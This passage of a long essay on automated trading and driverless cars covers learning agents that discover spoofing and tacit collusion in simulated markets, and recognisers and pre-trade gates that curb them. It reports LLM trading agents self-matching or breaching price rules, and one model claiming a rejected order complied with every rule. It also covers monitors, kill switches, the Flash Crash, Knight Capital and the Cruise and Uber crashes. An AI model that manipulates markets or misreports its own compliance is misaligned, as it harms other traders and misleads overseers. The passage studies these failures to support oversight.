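Both mechanisms come from a basic form of Q-learning that only reacts to past results. In a second working paper, which Goldstein summarises, the same researchers used programs that could also anticipate events and plan. These programs coordinated to manipulate the market without communicating. When the true value of an asset rose, they bought together and pushed the price above the new value. Trend-following traders joined in, and the programs sold to them before the price fell back. Prices became more volatile.

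Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because to collude is to make a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. His objection is reasonable for the noisy markets, where each program is too cautious and none is responding to a rival's restraint. It is weaker for the price triggers, which work like an agreement by punishing any program that deviates. In both cases, prices reveal less about what assets are worth, and large trades become more expensive for other traders. A ban that requires proof of an agreement would not cover this behaviour.

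### How closely the simulations resemble real markets

Goldstein thinks results of this kind are quite credible as a guide to real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in ordinary life, but he argues that this worry hardly applies to trading programs, which can't tell the two apart. However, a program trained in a simulated market learns how that market responds, so its strategy may still fail where other traders respond differently.

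Yang (2025), discussing the collusion paper at a workshop, describes its setting as an infinitely repeated game in which the researchers study the programs after their learning has stabilised. On a real exchange, competitors replace their software, news arrives, and rules change, so programs may never face each other under the same conditions long enough to learn which prices bring punishment.

Byrd's market has a similar weakness. His fast traders follow fixed strategies, so they carried on as before even when the largest waiting bids cost most of them an average of more than $750,000 a day. A real firm would switch off its program on the first morning. Coscia's victims did react, and at least one left the exchange. A learning program would probably earn much less from spoofing against opponents who adapt.

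The exponent of 0.1 used in the experiment on slow buying is also an extreme assumption, because it means that an order a thousandth of the size moves the price half as much. The model also executes each order before applying that order's lasting effect on the price. If the trader had to pay for that effect in full, the plan with 14 purchases and 7 sales would make a small loss, but the one with 18 purchases and 3 sales would still make a profit.

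Nandi and colleagues tested one of the basic assumptions, that displayed orders move prices, in ABIDES, the open-source simulator that Byrd also used. Its simulated traders follow their own rules for reacting to the order book. Orders displayed near the best price moved the market in their direction, but displaying six times as many moved it no further within the first second. Simulators in which the effect keeps growing with order size therefore probably overstate the profit from large false orders.

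*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which proposes a system of software agents to supervise AI in finance, concludes from several such studies that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". That is true in simulations where researchers made spoofing possible and then looked for it, but nobody knows how common it is on exchanges. Goldstein notes that researchers lack the data to tell because they can't see which traders use which algorithms.

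Still, the simulations don't have to be realistic in every detail to justify some concern. Coscia showed that spoofing can be profitable in a real market, so a program that learns by trading in one could discover it too. A program trained on a replay of old prices has no reason to learn to spoof, because nobody reacts to its orders and a false order can't earn anything. The risk arises when other traders do react, either in a simulator or because the program keeps learning after the firm deploys it.

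### A recogniser that discourages spoofing

The simplest way to keep a program from spoofing is to remove the actions spoofing requires. Byrd's restricted learner could not leave a bid waiting or cancel one, and its spoofing score was practically zero. But it made very little money, and no market maker could work under those restrictions.

Byrd wanted to keep all the actions available and discourage only certain sequences of them. Spoofing has no exact definition that he could put into a reward, but he could generate examples. He ran his handwritten spoofer and the honest traders in the simulator, cut their activity into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, and trained neural networks to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the honest traders'. The network he chose as his recogniser missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms on about 520,000 sequences not used in training.

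Byrd then tried two ways of using this recogniser to guide the learner. The first reduces the reward by multiplying any profit by 1 minus the recogniser's score, so a profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100. The second changes how the learner chooses actions. The recogniser scores the learner's recent history with each possible action added, and the learner multiplies that action's Q-value by 1 minus the score. This makes actions that would complete a suspicious sequence less attractive, but it can backfire when the Q-value is negative, because the multiplication brings it closer to zero and makes the action more likely.

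| Program | Spoofing score | Daily profit | Average daily loss of a fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| All actions, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Changed choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, for which Byrd gives separate figures.

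Guidance reduced the fast traders' losses by almost 90 percent and eliminated the rare disastrous days. Byrd concludes that the guided programs stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But they still cost each fast trader nearly 50 times as much as the restricted program did, and made about 50 times its profit. Some of the extra profit may come from lawful use of the extra actions, and some from misconduct that the recogniser misses. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because Byrd used the same recogniser to guide the training and evaluate the result. He acknowledges that his method can inhibit only what the recogniser detects. A better test would be to remove the guided program's waiting bids from each simulated day and measure how much of its profit remains.

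Byrd suggests that regulators could require firms to train their programs with several such recognisers. That seems sensible, since it would be odd for a firm that can recognise spoofing not to use that knowledge in training. Still, this is far from explicit ethical reasoning. Like Cointe and colleagues' asset manager, the program has a norm separate from its goal, but the norm is a number from a neural network. Nobody can read it as a rule, and the program can't explain which part of its behaviour looked like spoofing.

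### A reminder or a gate

Someone who uses a language model as a trading agent can instruct it to behave properly. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi and colleagues compared such instructions with pre-trade gates. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a lawful task, either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. In some sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. In others, gates rejected orders that were too large, that would leave the agent with orders resting at too many prices, or that would trade against the agent's own orders.

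Neither model triggered any alert on the buying task. As market makers, they triggered only one kind, the self-match, in which an agent trades with itself. The table shows Sonnet's results, with 30 sessions per condition. The last column counts the lots it both bought and sold.

| Condition | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder, no gates | 10 | 22.9 |
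| Reminder only | 2 | 20.4 |
| Gates only | 0 | 18.1 |
| Reminder and gates | 0 | 18.7 |

The reminder helped Sonnet considerably and had no detectable effect on how much it traded. It had no detectable benefit for Haiku, which had traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions without gates, and it reduced Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots, roughly a fifth. A firm can't assume that a sentence that improves one model will improve another, even one from the same company.

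The gates worked every time, but they reduced Sonnet's trades by about 15 percent. Their success doesn't mean that Sonnet behaved better. It still attempted 16 self-matches, but the gate rejected them all, which made a self-match alert impossible. The same happens whenever a gate is stricter than the alarm behind it. For example, if a gate caps an agent's waiting orders at twice the market's normal depth, an alarm set at three times the normal depth will never go off. A firm that wants to know how its agent behaves should therefore count rejected orders as well as alerts.

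Most of the lost trading was unrelated to self-matches. Of the 89 orders that the gates rejected, 63 were for resting at too many prices and 9 for exceeding the cap on total size. A gate that blocked only self-matches would have prevented every violation that Nandi and colleagues recorded, and probably with much less lost trading.

The self-matches look like carelessness. Sonnet placed a new order without checking it against an old one, and no session produced an alert for spoofing. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy, it refused in all 240 attempts. Byrd's learner had thousands of opportunities to learn that spoofing is profitable, whereas these models received a task and 12 minutes to carry it out. The result is reassuring about models that a customer instructs in words, but it provides little evidence about a language model that a firm has trained further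 on trading profits, which would have the same incentive as Byrd's learner.

The study covers two models, one wording of the reminder and a very simple market. Some sessions (7 to 8 percent) were incomplete because the simulator could not read a reply.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Another way to test language models is to ask them to judge misconduct, as Pandey and Rajwal did in *Evaluating the Ethical Judgment of Large Language Models in Financial Market Abuse Cases* (2025). This is useful if the model's job is to give advice or review other traders, but a model that judges misconduct well may still place improper orders when it trades.

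In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a DeepSeek model traded under rules based on those of mainland Chinese exchanges, which forbid trades more than 10 percent above or below the previous day's closing price. The closing price had been $102.30 and the current price was $118.10. The model noted that the price had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules. The simulator rejected the order. This fails the last part of the four-part test for explicit ethical reasoning, because the model's stated reason doesn't match its choice.

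To see how common such failures are, Luo and colleagues gave newer models $100,000 and 30 trading decisions each, under several sets of rules. The simulator rejected 8.9 percent of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 percent from Claude Fable and 18.9 percent from Kimi K3. Some rejections were for practical errors, such as trying to spend more cash than the model had. Breaches of market rules alone accounted for 8.0, 11.5 and 11.8 percent of orders, respectively. Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in about 42 percent of its sessions, which Luo and colleagues counted as free of violations.

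The models' instructions affected how often their orders were rejected. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6 percent with an aggressive trading persona and 3.2 percent with a conservative one. The other two models also had more rejected orders with the aggressive persona, and all three had more when told to maximise profit than when given neutral instructions. The simulated prices differed between these sessions, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable, but their direction was the same for all three models. A customer who tells an agent to trade boldly may also make it more careless about the rules.

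The models broke these rules even though they had no way to manipulate the market, since orders in *ReguSim* don't affect prices. *FinTrust* (2025) tested eleven language models on financial tasks, and all of them fell short on disclosure and on fiduciary alignment, which concerns the duty to put a client's interests first. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Language models as supervisors

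If a firm can't rely on one model to follow the rules, it might ask another to check the first model's orders. Luo and colleagues gave four models 256 orders from an earlier experiment, half of which the simulator had rejected. When Claude Fable saw only the rules, the trader's situation and the order, it wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to check the order against the rules reduced this to 2. Claude Fable never rejected a good order in any of these tests.

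The other three models showed no clear effect, so this isn't a general result about language models, but it is still a good reason for a supervisor to check an order before reading the trader's account of it. A rule such as the 10 percent price limit has little need for a language model, because a gate can compare two prices without error.

Manipulation is harder to check because it involves a pattern of orders. Luo and colleagues generated 900 test cases, half of them manipulative, and asked the models to judge a marked order from the few orders before and after it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of manipulative cases found. For comparison, they trained a simple statistical classifier on another 900 labelled cases.

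| Pattern | Best language model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trading | 73.4 (Claude Fable) | 81.3 |
| Spoofing | 83.5 (Claude Fable) | 100.0 |
| Pump and dump (driving a price up, then selling) | 71.4 (Kimi K3) | 76.8 |
| Churning (trading back and forth without need) | 80.0 (Claude Fable) | 88.0 |
| Marking the close (trading to move the closing price) | 70.5 (Kimi K3) | 100.0 |

The classifier was better at every pattern. The models also relied on clues that a real supervisor wouldn't have. In one version, account names hinted at the accounts' roles, and replacing the names with neutral labels lowered the models' scores by 8 to 18 percentage points. Kimi K3, the model with the highest overall score, found 92 percent of the manipulative orders, but about four in ten of its alarms were false. A firm whose market makers place thousands of orders a day couldn't investigate every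 alarm.

The comparison favours the classifier more than a real market would. The classifier learned from cases that the same software had generated, while the language models received no examples and, for marking the close, weren't told when the trading period ended. To train such a classifier on real data, a firm would need hundreds of labelled cases of manipulation, but it could be sure of the labels only in the few cases that regulators have proved.

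## Safety when no human can step in in time

Firms use software supervisors because people are too slow to check most orders. How much this slowness matters depends on whether people are supposed to approve each action before the machine takes it, watch the machine and interrupt it, or review what it did afterwards.

| | Approving each action | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
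| Driverless car | Too slow in traffic, but possible when the car has stopped to ask a question | Nobody is watching the road, though remote staff may notice a stranded car | Possible, from sensor recordings |
| High-frequency trading agent | Impossible | Too slow for a single order, but possible for a fault that lasts minutes | Possible, from trading records |
| Slower trading agent | Possible, if the owner leaves approval switched on | Possible | Possible |

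Human monitoring is less reliable than it sounds, because people stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had been looking at a phone. People can review decisions afterward no matter how fast they were made, but this only helps prevent later harm. Safeguards for the fastest decisions have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

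### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC published their findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects them. They reconstructed the first stage as follows, in New York time:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
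- **2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency traders and others bought many of these contracts. The high-frequency traders then began selling to reduce their holdings.
- **2:41 to 2:45.** Fast programs passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
- **2:45:28.** The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of trading volume, a rule that assumed high volume meant plenty of buyers. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the target rises from 900 contracts to 2,700, even if the extra trades are the same contracts changing hands. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

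The end of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the last six points took 5 milliseconds. That drop came from the sale of about 400 contracts through stop orders, which trigger automatically at a set price. The market reopened slightly higher after the pause and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

That pause applied only to the futures. In individual shares, many firms' systems had automatically paused trading when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. Some market makers withdrew. Others still had "stub quotes" in the order book, such as a bid of one cent, which met their duty to quote a price but were never expected to be accepted. Once the real bids were gone, some sell orders traded against the stub quotes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at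 least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier.

Not everyone accepts that the fund started the crash. The data firm Nanex found that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and that it made most of its sales after the market had reached its lowest point. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's audit records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days, with small holdings and high volume. This is hardly reassuring, because it means that ordinary trading that was harmless the day before helped to speed up the crash.

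### Knight Capital

Knight's failure had a much simpler cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to Power Peg, a function in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares already traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg.

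In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The engineers switched the code on with the same setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

When orders for the new scheme arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order had been filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, somewhat above Kumar's figure.

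Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool displayed no limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was busy. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

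The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed the limit in less than a second.

The SEC's findings contradict Kumar's description of the damage as confined to Knight, because other traders bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

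Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to disconnect a server, although people often cite the case as an example of machines acting too fast for their supervisors to intervene. Only the individual orders were too fast to stop. The staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a server, and they tried to repair the program while it was still trading. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

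### Price jumps that last less than a second

Smaller crashes happen far more often. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden jumps and falls in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. The usual definition, from Nanex, is a price change of more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, in at least ten steps in the same direction. Johnson and colleagues argue that the market enters an "all-machine phase" when crashes last less than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes less than about 950. People cannot react at these speeds, and the trading programs' responses to each other produce frequent extreme events.

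*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) blames the crashes on a market rule. US shares trade on many exchanges, and an exchange must normally pass an order on if another exchange displays a better price. A trader in a hurry can avoid this by using an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange fills at once without checking prices on other exchanges. In return, the trader must also send orders to take the best displayed price on every other exchange. The rule doesn't protect the second-best prices.

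Suppose a trader wants to sell 40 lots, and these are the bids:

| | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid | 10 lots at $10.00 | 10 lots at $10.00 |
| Second | 10 lots at $9.95 | 30 lots at $9.99 |
| Third | 10 lots at $9.90 | |

A patient seller takes both bids at $10.00 and sells the other 20 lots on B at $9.99, so the price falls by 0.1 percent. A seller using sweep orders can send the required 10 lots to B and the other 30 to A, where the price falls by 1 percent even though B still has buyers at $9.99.

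Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and classified 67.85 percent as started by sweep orders. In one, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. All but the first of its 58 trades carried the sweep-order label. The label doesn't show who sent an order, so the finding doesn't rule out fast programs as the senders.

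Later evidence also counts against a chain reaction between machines as the main cause. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in nearly 60 percent of 5,529 mini flash crashes from 2007 and 2008, a single order, which a person could have placed, moved the best price by at least 0.5 percent. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, which seriously limits the study of events this short.

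Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with much finer timing for 100 heavily traded stocks. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on one day during a wave of speculation. Large single jumps were again common. The gap between the best bid and offer typically widened before an event began, and the biggest jumps tended to involve little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the events most likely happen when traders cancel orders, leaving a brief shortage, and another order then trades at a very different price. Any kind of trader can cancel or place such orders, and the study doesn't exclude other causes.

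The sweep-order and shortage explanations are compatible, since a sweep order does the most damage when few orders are available to fill it. Neither requires programs to react to each other, so the count of 18,520 is good evidence that these events are common but weak evidence for an all-machine phase. Whatever the cause, nobody can interrupt an event that ends in half a second. Exchanges and regulators can make these events less frequent only by changing how orders work or by stopping extreme trades automatically.

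### A car that should have stayed still

When a machine meets something it can't handle, engineers usually want it to stop. For a driverless car, this means a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops in the safest place it can reach, often the side of the road.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both moved off when the light turned green. A woman was still crossing in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping.

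It then tried to pull over, driving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour with the woman trapped underneath before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so the car moved out of traffic instead of staying put. A side camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her after the collision. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

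Cruise staff showed regulators a video of the crash the next day, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond to a crash. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

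Cruise estimated that without the software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles. A company could easily test for years without seeing such a crash, but at that rate a fleet would be expected to have between 3 and 30 of them over 300 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet has now driven.

Stopping in the wrong place can also hurt people the car never touches. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian. Cruise disputed this and said the ambulance had room to pass. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of hesitant cars and "disjointed interactions with emergency services".

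A trading agent stops by cancelling its orders and placing no more. The Flash Crash showed that whether this is safe depends on how many others stop at the same moment, which no single agent can determine.

### Limits, pauses and remote help

**Pre-trade limits** cap the size or price of an order, or the total amount at risk. They are the only one of these protections that works before an order reaches the market, but they have to be in the right place. Knight checked orders entering its router but did not compare them with the orders coming out. Each order was small and looked normal by itself, so a size cap would have let them through. Only a cap on the running total could have stopped them. Limits that are too tight also block lawful trades, as they did in *TradeGauntlet*.

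**Kill switches** disconnect a program from the market. Someone has to decide to use one, unless the firm links it to an automatic limit. A kill switch also doesn't undo trades. If Knight had disconnected after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell a very large number of unwanted shares. Svetlova cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that firms unsure what their AI is doing may all switch it off at once. They might then switch it back on only if others did the same, so a precaution that is sensible for each firm could leave the market without traders.

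**Circuit breakers** let an exchange pause trading for everyone. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked well because it gave buyers time to return without requiring anyone to understand what had gone wrong. US regulators later extended pauses to individual shares. But traders who see a pause coming may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had halted trading for the day twice and critics blamed it for speeding up the falls.

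**Remote assistance** connects a car to a person who can answer questions or suggest a route, usually without steering. It helps only if the car can wait safely for the answer and the answer is right. In one case, a worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Many cars may also need help at once. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. A company that staffs remote assistance for a normal day will have too few workers in an emergency, when blocked streets do the most harm.

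All five protections, including the minimal-risk manoeuvre, depend on someone having chosen the right response beforehand. The automatic ones are fast but apply that response even where it makes no sense, as the Cruise car did. Those that involve a person are more flexible but too slow for the fastest failures.

### Control without intervention

If nobody can intervene, it may seem that people have given up control. The theory of meaningful human control, on which Suryana and colleagues based their supervisor for driverless cars, denies this. It sets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to press a button:

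- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people, including their values, plans and intentions.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace that behaviour to at least one person who understands the system and can properly answer for it.

People may have the authority to stop a system without meeting either condition for control, tracking or tracing. By this standard, the staff at Knight weren't in control of their router. Tracking failed because the router kept trading after it had filled every customer's order, so it was no longer responding to anybody's reasons. Tracing failed because nobody at the firm knew what the eighth server was running.

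The Cruise car also failed the first condition, since nobody had a reason to want it to move. It is less clear whether the car met the tracing condition. Engineers had written the pull-over response and presumably understood it, but they had not foreseen what it would do to a person under the car. The theory doesn't specify how much of a system's behaviour someone must foresee to count as understanding it.

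The Flash Crash is a harder case. Each trading program may have done roughly what its owner wanted, so tracking fails only if the reasons of other investors count too. Even if each program had an owner who understood it, nobody understood how the programs would behave together. Meaningful human control is a useful test for one machine and its makers, but applying it to many machines at once requires a regulator's view of the whole market.

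### Whether ethical reasoning would have helped

Knight Capital needed better engineering. Even a router programmed to trade only what customers had ordered would have needed the missing count of filled shares to determine when an order was complete. A working trading limit or a second technician to check the installation would have cost far less than a program that could reason about its duties.

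A simple limit might also have helped at the start of the Flash Crash, since the fund could have set its program to stop selling below a certain price. Ethical reasoning looks more relevant to the market makers that withdrew, because leaving harmed the people who needed to sell. But a single program that stayed would have bought from everybody, lost its money and then stopped trading too. By the worst moment, bids in the E-mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. A duty to stay works only if it binds many market makers at once, so exchanges and regulators have to impose it. Later that year they banned stub quotes and required market makers to quote prices closer to the market.

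The Cruise crash was mainly a failure of perception, but reasoning about harm could have made that failure less serious. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, staying still is better whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 0.1 percent. The car had just hit something after detecting a pedestrian in front of it, so a planner that accounted for its own uncertainty would have stayed put. Designers can do this calculation in advance and write a rule that after a possible collision with a person, the car must not move until somebody has checked underneath. The rule would protect people as well as a calculation made on the road would, and it would be easier to test.

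Explicit reasoning is more useful when a stopped car is blocking an ambulance. The car has good reasons both to stay still and to move, and a fixed rule in favour of either will sometimes be wrong. The car would have to recognise the ambulance, work out its route and compare the danger of moving with the danger of delaying the ambulance. Waymo's school bus fault came from an exception of this kind, when cars wrongly calculated that they were in the way. Designers who allow the exception should therefore rank it below the rule about people under the car, and have the car call for help when it can't satisfy both.

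## Who answers for what the machine did

When safeguards fail, the people harmed want compensation, an explanation and often someone to blame. With an ordinary machine, courts look to whoever made or operated it. Some philosophers think that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can no longer predict what those machines will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about autonomous weapons that do something that would normally be a war crime. Put together, the argument has five steps:

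1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict what it will do once it has learned from experience.
3. Its operators can't predict this either, and they don't control each action.
4. The machine can't deserve blame, because punishing it would be pointless.
5. Therefore, nobody deserves blame.

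Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* applies the argument to a self-driving car that hits someone. If Matthias and Sparrow are right, holding anyone responsible for the injury would be unjustified.

The argument demands more foresight than blame usually requires. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite or when, but she knows it may bite someone, and people blame her if she lets it off the lead in a playground. Cruise estimated how often its cars would have another crash like the one in San Francisco if it didn't change the software. It couldn't have predicted where the crash would happen or who would be hurt, but a company that can estimate how often a type of harm will happen has foreseen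 that harm. The makers also had complete control over the choice to release a machine they couldn't fully predict.

Another reply is that a machine has no right to act freely, so whoever uses it to pursue a goal lends it their own freedom and is responsible for the result from the start. This works well for a taxi company or a trading firm. It is harsher on a Robinhood customer who connects an AI agent to an account and has no way to test the agent.

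Companies can also accept liability in advance, as Volvo did in 2015 when it promised to take full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Such a promise settles who pays but not whether anyone did wrong, though payment may be more urgent for an injured cyclist. People already accept that some harms have no culprit, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The absence of a culprit becomes dangerous when it also removes the pressure on companies to prevent crashes.

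Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human who is nominally in charge of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the company that built it.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit her at about 39 miles per hour and killed her. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

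The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into its path. It could not treat someone crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited another second before reacting, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent needless braking. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

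The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

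There was no responsibility gap here, because Vasquez could have braked and Uber's engineers had made deliberate choices whose risks they could foresee, including the one-second delay. The car had not learned to behave in ways they did not understand. The case fits Elish's description much better. Vasquez neglected her job, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. But Uber relied on her to stay alert alone for hours, and she received the only criminal conviction even though she had the least influence over the design.

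### A verdict against Tesla

A civil jury divided the responsibility differently in a later case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

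The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

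The car was not an autonomous vehicle, so the verdict is only indirect evidence of how juries will decide cases in which no human is expected to watch the road. It does show that a court can hold more than one party responsible. McGee's carelessness did not clear the company, which could have expected some drivers to be careless. With no driver to take two thirds of the responsibility, a manufacturer would presumably bear more of it, unless the victim or another road user was at fault.

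### Britain's authorised companies

Britain has assigned responsibility through legislation instead of waiting for court verdicts. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle behaves while it drives itself. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to carry out its duties. Vehicles that can complete a journey without a responsible person on board also need a licensed operator.

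| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Authorised company | How the vehicle drives itself |
| Operator of a vehicle with nobody in charge | Maintenance, breakdowns and other incidents |
| Person in the driver's seat, if the vehicle needs one | Insurance, roadworthiness, children's seat belts, and driving after the vehicle has properly asked them to take over |
| Insurer | Paying victims first, then recovering the money from whoever was at fault |

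The insurer's duty comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which an injured cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective.

The person in the seat can't be prosecuted for a driving offence the vehicle commits while driving itself. If the vehicle runs a red light, a regulator can investigate and sanction the company. The regulator can also act on a pattern across a fleet, such as repeated stops in yellow box junctions. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame and publish recommendations. The Act also makes it a crime for an authorised company to give the authorities false safety information, as Cruise did in the United States.

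The Act avoids the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility to a role, regardless of what any particular engineer controlled or foresaw. A company can't escape that responsibility by showing that its neural network did something unpredictable, because it accepted responsibility for the vehicle's behaviour when it applied for authorisation. There may still be no individual who deserves blame.

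The moral crumple zone could return when a vehicle prompts its user to take over. A person who has been reading for an hour may have only seconds to understand the situation, and becomes legally responsible once the handover period ends. The draft safety principles don't cover the handover, which *Automated vehicles* leaves to other parts of the regulations. Much of the protection for users will depend on the length of the handover period.

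The scheme isn't fully operating yet. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the government doesn't expect to finish implementing it until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

### Insurers and traffic police in 2026

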